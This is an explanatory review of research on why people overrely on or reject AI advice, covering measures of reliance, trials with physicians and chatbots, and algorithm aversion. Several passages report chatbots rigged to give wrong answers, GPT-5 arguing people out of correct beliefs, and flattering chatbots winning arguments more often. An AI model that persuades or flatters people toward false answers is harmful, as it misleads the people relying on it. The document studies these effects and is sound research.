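# Overtrust and mistrust of AI recommendations, and how being monitored changes reliance on them

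## What counts as too much or too little trust in AI advice?

People overtrust an AI adviser when they trust it more than its performance justifies, and mistrust it when they trust it less. Suppose a program labels a mole in a photograph malignant, and a dermatologist must decide whether to remove it. If the program is wrong and the dermatologist follows its advice, a healthy patient has a needless operation. If the program is right and the dermatologist overrules it, a cancer goes untreated. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance.

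Researchers have run experiments in which software recommends and a person decides, with endoscopists classifying growths in the bowel, crowd workers sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones, and laypeople predicting whether an offender will be arrested again. This research began before modern AI, with autopilots, factory controls and alarms, and most of its vocabulary comes from that work. A newer question is how reliance changes when an employer, a colleague or software is also observing the person who receives the advice. Answering it requires clear definitions, since different fields use the same words differently, and a way to tell good use of advice from bad.

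### Trust, compliance and reliance

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can bias operators' decisions or lead them to stop checking the machine. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. Designers often choose how sensitive to make an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, and operators who have heard too many false alarms start ignoring them. A person who ignores good advice may therefore be reacting sensibly to a badly designed system. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for what is left for the people in it, which Parasuraman and Riley held can promote both misuse and disuse.

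Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, asked what part trust plays when people rely on automation too much or too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is not worth the effort.

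Compliance and reliance are behaviours. Compliance means following a particular recommendation. Reliance is the extent to which someone lets the AI's advice determine what they do over many decisions. Neither always matches how much the person trusts the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Someone who generally trusts an adviser may also decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong.

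People's stated trust in an AI is only loosely related to how they use its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that compared what participants said about their reliance on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, which means the questionnaire accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A researcher who only asks people whether they trust an AI therefore learns rather little about what they do with its advice.

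Definitions differ in how sharply they separate trust from behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) goes partway towards treating trust as behaviour by describing it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust in AI" for the behaviour itself, because economists mostly observe choices. Lee and See's objection to such definitions still seems right. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, so including behaviour in the definition of trust attributes their effects to trust.

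Research on alarms gives compliance and reliance narrower meanings than the ones above. Compliance is doing what an alert calls for, and reliance is refraining from action as long as no alert sounds. With a smoke detector, leaving the building when it goes off is compliance, and sleeping while it is silent is reliance. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, and Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain it in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*.

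### Calibration, and two standards for a mistake

Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust, or mistrust, falls short of them. They added that trust can be too coarse. In their terms, trust has poor resolution when someone feels almost the same about a program that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 95 per cent of the time. It has low specificity when someone trusts a program equally on all moles, though it is good with common ones and bad with rare ones.

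A person can overrely on an AI without overtrusting it. Suppose an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a user who knows this exact figure follows its advice every time. The user accepts wrong advice five times, and each of these is an instance of overreliance, even though the user's trust was perfectly calibrated.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a mistake. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) judge by the outcome, so getting the best out of an AI means following its recommendations if and only if they are correct. Irlenbusch judges by the evidence the person had, so underreliance means rejecting a useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well, and overreliance means following one despite evidence that it is unreliable. Irlenbusch adds that some refusals are not calibration errors, since people may object on principle to a machine making a certain kind of decision.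 The evidence standard is fairer to the person, but the outcome standard is far easier to measure, and experiments nearly always use it. Most published figures on overreliance therefore include some people who reasonably followed advice that turned out to be wrong, as well as people who judged badly.

### The two-stage experiment

To measure how advice changes a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. The usual method, taken from psychological research on human advisers, is to have participants give an answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used a design of this kind. In many workplaces, though, the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. People who have just committed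 to their own answer may be more inclined to defend it, so two-stage experiments may understate how much people defer to AI in ordinary use.

When the answers are numbers, researchers commonly summarise the change as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A manager guesses that a project will take 40 days, an AI estimates 60, and the manager settles on 45. The manager moved 5 days across a 20-day gap, so the weight of advice is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the manager ignored the AI, 0.5 means splitting the difference, and 1 means adopting the AI's estimate completely. The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. It also doesn't account for how long the project actually takes. The manager moved too little if it takes 60 days, and shouldn't have moved at all if it takes 40.

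For yes-or-no questions, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that account for the correct answer. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Each rate runs from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would have taken every good correction and no bad advice.

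The two rates leave out all cases in which the AI confirmed the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have not agreed on whether to exclude these cases. Ten of their 22 studies used rates like Schemmer's. Another ten used an older count that treats any final answer matching wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had already reached that answer alone.

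### A hundred decisions

In an invented example, a person faces 100 yes-or-no cases and would get 70 right alone, while the AI gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the person gets wrong than on the others. Both are then right in 56 cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 100), only the person is right in 14, only the AI is right in 24, and neither is right in 6. Because there are only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 62 cases and disagree in 38.

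If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, their final score depends only on how they handle the 38 disagreements. A person who ignores the AI gets 70 right, and one who always follows it gets 80. Someone who could tell perfectly when the AI was right would accept all 24 good corrections, reject all 14 pieces of bad advice, and get 94. They would still get the last 6 wrong, because neither they nor the AI proposed the right answer.

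Real people fall in between. Ruth accepts 18 of the 24 good corrections and resists 7 of the 14 bad ones, which gives her 56 + 18 + 7 = 81. Karl accepts only 6 of the good corrections but resists all 14 bad ones, which gives him 56 + 6 + 14 = 76.

| | Good corrections accepted (of 24) | Bad advice resisted (of 14) | Final answers right | Final answers matching the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
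| Always follows the AI | 24 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 24 | 14 | 94 | 86 |
| Ruth | 18 | 7 | 81 | 87 |
| Karl | 6 | 14 | 76 | 68 |

The last column is the rate of agreement with the AI, a common measure and the easiest one for an employer to collect. By itself, it is nearly useless as a measure of judgement. Ruth matches the AI 87 times and the perfect discriminator matches it 86 times, though their scores are 13 points apart. A person who took all 14 pieces of bad advice and only 10 of the good corrections would also match the AI 86 times, but would get only 66 right, fewer than they could have alone. The share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice has the same defect, because it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

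The older way of counting overreliance also includes errors that the AI didn't cause. In this example, the AI is wrong in 20 cases. Someone who never looked at its advice would still give the same wrong answer in 6 of them, and so would score 30 per cent for overreliance. If an experiment doesn't record people's first answers, researchers can't remove those cases individually, and the sensible comparison is with a group that had no AI.

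In the example, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but when it disagrees with the person it is right in only 24 cases out of 38, or 63 per cent, because many of its correct answers are to questions the person had already got right. A user who relies on the 80 per cent figure during a disagreement therefore overestimates the advice just when it matters. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad still does better by following the AI, because it is right in more than half of the disagreements and gets 80 answers right overall to the person's 70. Schemmer and colleagues make the same point when they say that if errors showed no pattern and nobody could spot them, people should always follow an AI that does better than they do and never follow one that does worse.

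What counts as "appropriate reliance" is partly a matter of choice. Schemmer and colleagues require the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone. Ruth meets this standard by a single case, with 81 against the AI's 80. Karl does not meet it, but a looser definition would count him as a success because the AI improved his score by 6.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Ruth accepts more advice of both kinds than Karl does, and they may also differ in how well they can tell the kinds apart. Signal detection theory, first developed for problems such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen, quantifies both differences.

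We can model a person as accepting advice that contradicts their first answer when it seems convincing enough to pass some threshold. Right advice seems more convincing than wrong advice on average, but the two overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between how convincing right and wrong advice seem on average, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the person cannot tell them apart. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold. It is negative for a lenient person, who tends to accept advice, positive for a strict person, who tends to refuse it, and zero for someone who leans neither way.

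Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this to AI advice as follows. Let H be the share of right opposing advice that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong opposing advice that the person accepts. H is the same as Schemmer's relative AI reliance, and F is one minus relative self-reliance. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

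The formula doesn't work for Karl because he accepted no bad advice, and z(0) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the standard correction, which adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of cases. With that correction, Ruth has a sensitivity of about 0.64 and a criterion of −0.32, while Karl has a sensitivity of 1.19 and a criterion of 1.24. Karl looks like the better judge of advice, but he gets five fewer answers right because he is so strict that he rejects three quarters of the good corrections. If he kept the same sensitivity and moved his criterion to zero, he would get between 83 and 84 answers right, more than Ruth.

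Karl's higher sensitivity is weak evidence of talent, though. If he had followed just one of the 14 pieces of bad advice, it would have dropped to 0.64, level with Ruth's. Participants in these experiments often see only a dozen or two cases each (16 in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues), so averages over many people are much more reliable than one person's figures.

The right criterion for accepting AI advice depends on how often opposing advice is correct and how harmful each kind of error is, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out for detection tasks generally. Missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering a biopsy on a false alarm, so a dermatologist has reason to accept a warning of cancer on weaker evidence than a reassurance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient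 for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. Whatever the criterion, greater sensitivity to whether the advice is correct is always better.

Berger and colleagues estimated how people respond to AI advice from ten existing data sets, which cover more than 41,000 decisions by dermatologists, endoscopists and crowd workers. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity of roughly 0.4 and a strict criterion of about 0.6. Someone who behaved like that in the hundred cases would get about 75 right, fewer than by always following the AI. The percentages are approximate because, for four of the data sets, Berger and colleagues had to infer switching by comparing people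 who had advice with others who had none. Still, people in experiments of this type, who usually commit to an answer before seeing the advice, probably do discriminate poorly between right and wrong advice and mostly stick to their own answers.

Considering both quantities can also change the interpretation of a published result. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 people judged hotel reviews with plain AI advice, on reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong half the time. They kept 71.9 per cent of their right answers against wrong advice, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But they switched to right advice in only 29.6 per cent of cases. They therefore accepted about 30 per cent of the right advice and 28 per cent of the wrong, a sensitivity very close to zero, which suggests that they kept their right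 answers mostly because they were reluctant to change their minds.

The same check applies to interventions meant to improve reliance. An intervention that makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, shifts their criterion without changing their sensitivity. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result that fits this description. Written explanations led people to follow the AI more, and the effect did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice. Such an intervention can still raise scores if good corrections outnumber bad ones. With a worse AI, scores would fall, since people would have learned nothing about when to believe it.

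### Three kinds of monitoring

So far we have considered a person who receives AI advice while no one is watching. Many workplaces add an observer, and what the observer looks at matters a great deal.

An AI may check or grade a decision after it has been made. For example, a dermatologist makes a diagnosis, perhaps without any advice, and a program then compares it with its own reading. If the program can overturn the diagnosis, the arrangement is AI review. The dermatologist has a reason to avoid errors the program will catch, and possibly to care less about errors it will miss, but there may be no advice to rely on too much or too little.

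In other workplaces, another person can see how the worker uses the AI. This is visible reliance. For example, a head of department might open a report showing how often each doctor agreed with the program, even though that agreement rate doesn't distinguish Ruth from someone with perfect judgement. Doctors who know about the report may have image concerns, which are worries about what others will infer from their choices about their skill, effort or judgement. These concerns could make doctors follow the AI more or less often, because following it can look lazy or incompetent, and overruling it can look reckless if the patient turns out to be ill.

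The AI that gives the advice may also monitor its user. For example, the program that labels the mole records how long the dermatologist studied the picture and whether the final diagnosis differed from its label. It may flag differences or adjust its later advice. A dermatologist who resents being monitored could then trust the advice less, because it comes from the same program. Fear of being flagged could also lead the dermatologist to follow the advice without trusting it.

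These arrangements overlap in practice. If the head of department reads the program's records, the dermatologist faces both visible reliance and a watching adviser, and we could not tell from an experiment that changed both at once which one altered the behaviour. A finding about one arrangement also doesn't necessarily apply to another. For instance, if people work harder when software grades them, that would not be evidence that they follow its recommendations less when their manager can see whether they follow them.

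## Why do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

Psychologists took up this question in the 1990s, when computers were taking over routine monitoring in aircraft cockpits. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers carry out a simulated flight. All the volunteers could see instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than people who didn't.

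Some of their mistakes were errors of omission, in which they missed a problem that the instruments showed but the computer failed to announce. Others were errors of commission, in which they followed the computer's recommendation although the instruments and their own training contradicted it. Both are signs of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Experiments with modern AI mostly study errors of commission, because a chatbot nearly always gives an answer.

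In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would stop following a robot they had just seen fail. The robot guided each of 26 participants through a building, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions. In smaller follow-up tests the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Participants may have guessed that the fire wasn't real, so the experiment is better evidence of how readily people treat a machine as being in charge than of what they would do in a real fire.

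### A chatbot made wrong on purpose

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people an adapted, seven-puzzle version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check their intuitions. In each puzzle, the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

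Most participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot inside the questionnaire as much as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those without it got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Some of the other results cover every puzzle, while others cover only those on which people asked the chatbot.

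| First experiment, group with the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Puzzles counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% | All |
| Followed its answer | 92.7% | 79.8% | Only those on which they consulted it |
| Answered correctly | 71.0% | 31.5% | All, whether or not they consulted it |

When people asked the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about four times in five. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without a chatbot also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer.

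The fall in correct answers is a better measure of the harm. It was about 14 points over all puzzles, from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, but this average includes puzzles on which people never asked the chatbot. If people who did not ask did as well as the group without a chatbot, the loss where people did ask was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), or roughly one correct answer lost for every four times people consulted a wrong chatbot. That assumption seems sound, since in the two later experiments people who hardly used the chatbot scored much like people who had none.

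Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, compared with 65.3 per cent in the group without it. These ratings covered the whole test, including puzzles on which people had not asked for help. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy.

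In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Of 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for participants who had neither pay nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent against 87.6. From these rates, we calculate that sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the criterion stayed lenient, moving only from −1.0 to −0.8. This suggests that people became better at telling when the chatbot was wrong, not just more suspicious of it.

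The improvement looks smaller when we compare it with how well people did alone. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, and on that puzzle pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. On all the puzzles for which the chatbot was wrong, whether or not people consulted it, accuracy rose from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent. Accuracy was thus about 12 points lower with a wrong chatbot than alone when people had no pay or feedback, and about 19 points lower when they had both. The difference between those gaps could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the gap shrank. People probably rejected more wrong answers largely because they were solving more of the puzzles themselves. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

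Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show that people adopted wrong answers, but not how much they scrutinised them first. Someone might have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. The puzzles also made the chatbot's wrong answers easier to accept, because each was one that many people already found attractive. By the evidence standard, which judges people by what they had reason to believe, many of these participants acted reasonably. If a chatbot usually solves such puzzles, accepting its answer is sensible, and the participants had no way of knowing that someone had rigged this one.

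### Physicians and planted errors

Doctors have more knowledge to check advice against, and more practice in checking it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

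Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. Training had evidently not stopped the errors from misleading physicians, and a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a nudge would help.

The raw gap between the groups' scores is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an effect of 14.0 because they used a statistical model to adjust for other influences on the scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group can easily be a little stronger than the other by chance. If the stronger group receives the flawed advice, the raw gap understates how much the errors lowered scores, and adjusting for the imbalance widens the gap. Adjustment also widened the gap in the share of cases in which physicians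 named the right leading diagnosis, from 14.4 points to 18.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main effect runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, which includes the raw figure.

Both versions of the main effect are averages over all six cases, though the researchers tampered with the advice in only three. If performance on the other three did not change, the adjusted loss on the tampered cases was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among participants who consulted ChatGPT, since only about 70 per cent in each group did so, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial for doctors.

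The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces clinical-trial records, lists 18 points for the most accurate leading diagnosis and one for each plausible alternative or relevant finding, so a physician who reasoned well but chose the wrong disease would lose most of the points. The trial's other registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025) in the AEA RCT Registry, gives the leading diagnosis at most two points, which would probably have produced a smaller gap.

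In response to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source misleads physicians. A mistaken note from a colleague, for example, may also lead them to make errors. The trial cannot rule this out, because both of its groups received advice from ChatGPT. To test it, researchers would have to give another group of physicians the same recommendations, errors included, but attribute them to a human colleague. Better performance in this group would show that the source matters. If these physicians did just as badly, Zwaan and colleagues would be right, and training doctors to be wary of AI in particular would not address the cause.

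Adding a group with no advice would show whether bad AI advice is worse than none. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues included such a baseline in a study of AI models that interpret medical images. Systematically biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The result confirms that wrong AI advice does harm, but wrong advice from a person might have done as much.

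*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing comparison of human and AI advisers. In one of its four experiments, people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then exchanged messages with an adviser who argued for a particular answer. The adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and nobody told people which. After four such conversations, they had a final one in which the adviser always argued against their original answer. When arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-5 persuaded people 63 per cent of the time and human advisers 33 per cent.

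GPT-5 and the human advisers sent different messages, so this result may be weaker evidence against Zwaan and colleagues than it seems. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematical arguments in 59 per cent of conversations, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. Some of the humans also gave up the position they had to defend, which GPT-5 never did. The human advisers were members of the public, so a knowledgeable colleague might have been much more persuasive.

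Whether people believed they were talking to an AI seems to have mattered less. Of those with a human adviser, 53 per cent mistakenly thought it was an AI. They adopted the adviser's answer 51 per cent of the time, not significantly different from 47 per cent for the rest. Since people formed these beliefs themselves, this is weaker evidence than a randomly assigned label would give. Still, it suggests that Zwaan and colleagues may be right about the label but overlook that, in practice, an AI can argue for a false answer better than most people can.

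### Saved effort

People may follow wrong advice because accepting it takes much less work than checking it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, quotes an early version of this explanation from Skitka and colleagues, who thought that automated cues made people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they had. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

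Shaw and Nave measured how much their participants enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on it consulted the chatbot less and did better on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong. Across all three experiments, they were also more likely to correct a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. This fits the idea that people defer to save effort, although people who enjoy effortful thinking may also differ from others in other ways.

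Time pressure did not increase overreliance in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, even though people in a hurry have more reason to skip checking. Half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent among participants without a time limit. The deadline did make people less able to do better than the chatbot. Under time pressure, they replaced its wrong answer with the right one only 6.2 per cent of the time, about 12 points less than otherwise, and more of them rejected the advice but gave another wrong answer.

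*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) similarly found that a deadline did not make automation bias more frequent in pathology, although it seemed to make the resulting errors more serious. Automation bias in its purest form, an error that would have been unlikely without the AI, occurred in only about 7 per cent of cases. With so few such errors, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of time pressure. The low rate is also a useful corrective to the higher figures from experiments in which the AI is wrong half the time.

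### Assumed authority

People may also follow a machine because they believe its judgement is better than their own. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the system a good reputation, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

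The supposed AI gave only a category on a standard scale of suspicion, with no arguments, so the radiologists had little to judge by except the image and their belief in the system. Accuracy fell partly because they lacked helpful advice, since the comparison is with cases where the suggestions were correct, not with unaided reading. But experienced radiologists probably would not have misjudged more than half of these images unless the suggestions had influenced them. Experience helped, presumably because it gave them more confidence in what they saw.

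People who trust AI more are also more likely to follow its wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a person whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. This trust is a general attitude toward AI, so it can lead people to accept a bad answer before they have any evidence about the particular system.

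People may also follow wrong advice because it cites a source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical questions first alone and then with an AI. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, physicians resisted its advice 92 per cent of the time if it had no citation, but only 35 per cent of the time if it had one. They also accepted correct advice more often with a citation, 77 per cent of the time against 34. With citations, physicians had a far more lenient criterion for accepting advice, and their sensitivity to whether it was right fell from about 1.0 to 0.4. Advice with citations may have differed from other advice in other ways, but physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to stop checking.

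The AI still helped them overall. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

Deference to an AI is hard to correct when people cannot see its errors. In two of their other experiments, Jones and colleagues had a chatbot argue for either the right or the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, then discuss a fifth question with the same person. The person had been unsure about this question, and the chatbot always disagreed with their first answer. Participants who had learned the correct answer after each conversation adopted the chatbot's position on the fifth question 61 per cent of the time when its earlier answers had all been wrong, compared with 95 per cent when they had all been right. Among participants who had received no feedback, the rates were 89 and 90 per cent, respectively.

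### Fluent wording

Unlike cockpit computers, which displayed messages, chatbots write polished, confident prose. People often take fluency as a sign of competence, so a well-written error may be more convincing than a clumsy one. As part of their explanation, Shaw and Nave think that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative and so feel less need to examine it. But their chatbot always answered in much the same style, so their experiment cannot show what effect the wording had. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the studies it found had not tested this explanation directly.

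Jones and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In one experiment with 420 students, an AI contradicted the correct answer that each student had been most confident in. It changed the student's mind 42 per cent of the time when it argued in a conversation, and 17 per cent of the time when it only displayed a sentence stating its wrong answer. Chance would have produced about 3 per cent, so some people will give up a correct belief merely because an AI contradicts it. The conversation persuaded many more, but it added both arguments and fluent phrasing, and we cannot tell how much each contributed.

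In the transcripts of all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that chatbots that flattered the person in their first message were more likely to win the argument. But they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the reason those chatbots won, and GPT-5 was highly persuasive while flattering people far less than GPT-4.5. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found in an experiment that written explanations can also increase overreliance.

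The radiologists saw only a category and Skitka's volunteers had only simple prompts, yet both groups followed wrong advice, so fluent wording isn't necessary for overreliance. It probably makes overreliance worse, especially when someone already has the correct answer and a bare assertion wouldn't change their mind.

### Shared responsibility

People sometimes make less effort in a group than they would alone, because the outcome no longer depends only on them. The same might happen when a person works with an AI. A radiologist who knows that an AI has also checked a mammogram may feel that a mistake would not be entirely their fault, and so look less carefully.

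It is plausible that people follow wrong advice because they feel less responsible for the decision, but this explanation has the weakest support of the four. Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender partly as handing over responsibility, yet they did not measure whether participants felt less responsible, and they leave personal accountability to future research. The mammogram experiment can't isolate this explanation either, because radiologists would follow the AI's suggestion whether they felt less responsible or thought the AI knew better. A proper test has to change how accountable people feel while keeping the advice the same. Some experiments do this by making people justify their decisions, or by keeping the AI's results on file, where others can later compare them with the radiologist's.

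### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

Wrong AI advice can keep influencing people after they stop receiving it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) taught psychology students to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the students, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. The students had to pass a practice test before they used the AI, so they already knew the rule.

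In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples. About half of them saw a label, "positive" or "negative", above each image and believed it came from an AI. The labels were right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which had cells in the same 40-to-60 proportion and appeared only after the students had seen ten correct labels. Those ten were harder than most, but anyone who looked carefully could classify them. Students without labels misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten, and students with labels misclassified 2.21. Results varied widely among students with labels (standard deviation 3.17), which suggests that some followed the AI on most of these samples while many others rarely did.

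In a second experiment by Vicente and Matute, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI's biased labels and then 25 without them, while 99 others worked unassisted throughout. The people who had used the AI kept making its characteristic error after the labels were removed.

None of the four explanations easily accounts for this. With no advice on the screen, the participants could not save effort by deferring, had no authority or fluent argument to defer to, and had nobody to share the blame. After repeatedly seeing a certain kind of tissue labelled positive, they had probably learned to see it as positive themselves, despite the rule they had been taught. The effect may well be smaller in a hospital, because doctors have years of experience, while the participants were judging an invented disease by a rule they had learned minutes earlier. But a hospital may also use the same program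 for years, which could strengthen the effect.

If people do absorb an AI's errors in this way, two-stage experiments will miss some of the harm, because they treat a person's first answer as independent of the AI. After long use of a biased system, that first answer may already contain the system's error. When the AI then gives the same wrong answer, the researcher records an agreement, and the usual rates of reliance exclude agreements.

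## Why do people reject AI advice that is right?

In many experiments, including those that Berger and colleagues analysed, people reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice. This reluctance is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing human predictions with statistical formulas and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour found that formulas had an average advantage of about 10 per cent. Yet Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) point out in *Algorithm Aversion* that experts and laypeople often still preferred human forecasts.

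### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people abandon an algorithm once they see it err, and ran five experiments to test this. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how successful real past students had been, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants began with 15 practice students, and after each one they saw how accurate their own forecast, the model's forecast or both had been. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

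The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for people's own. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion. The term now covers any tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative.

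The effect also appeared when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, although their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The effect was modest in the largest experiment. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63 per cent chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 per cent if they had.

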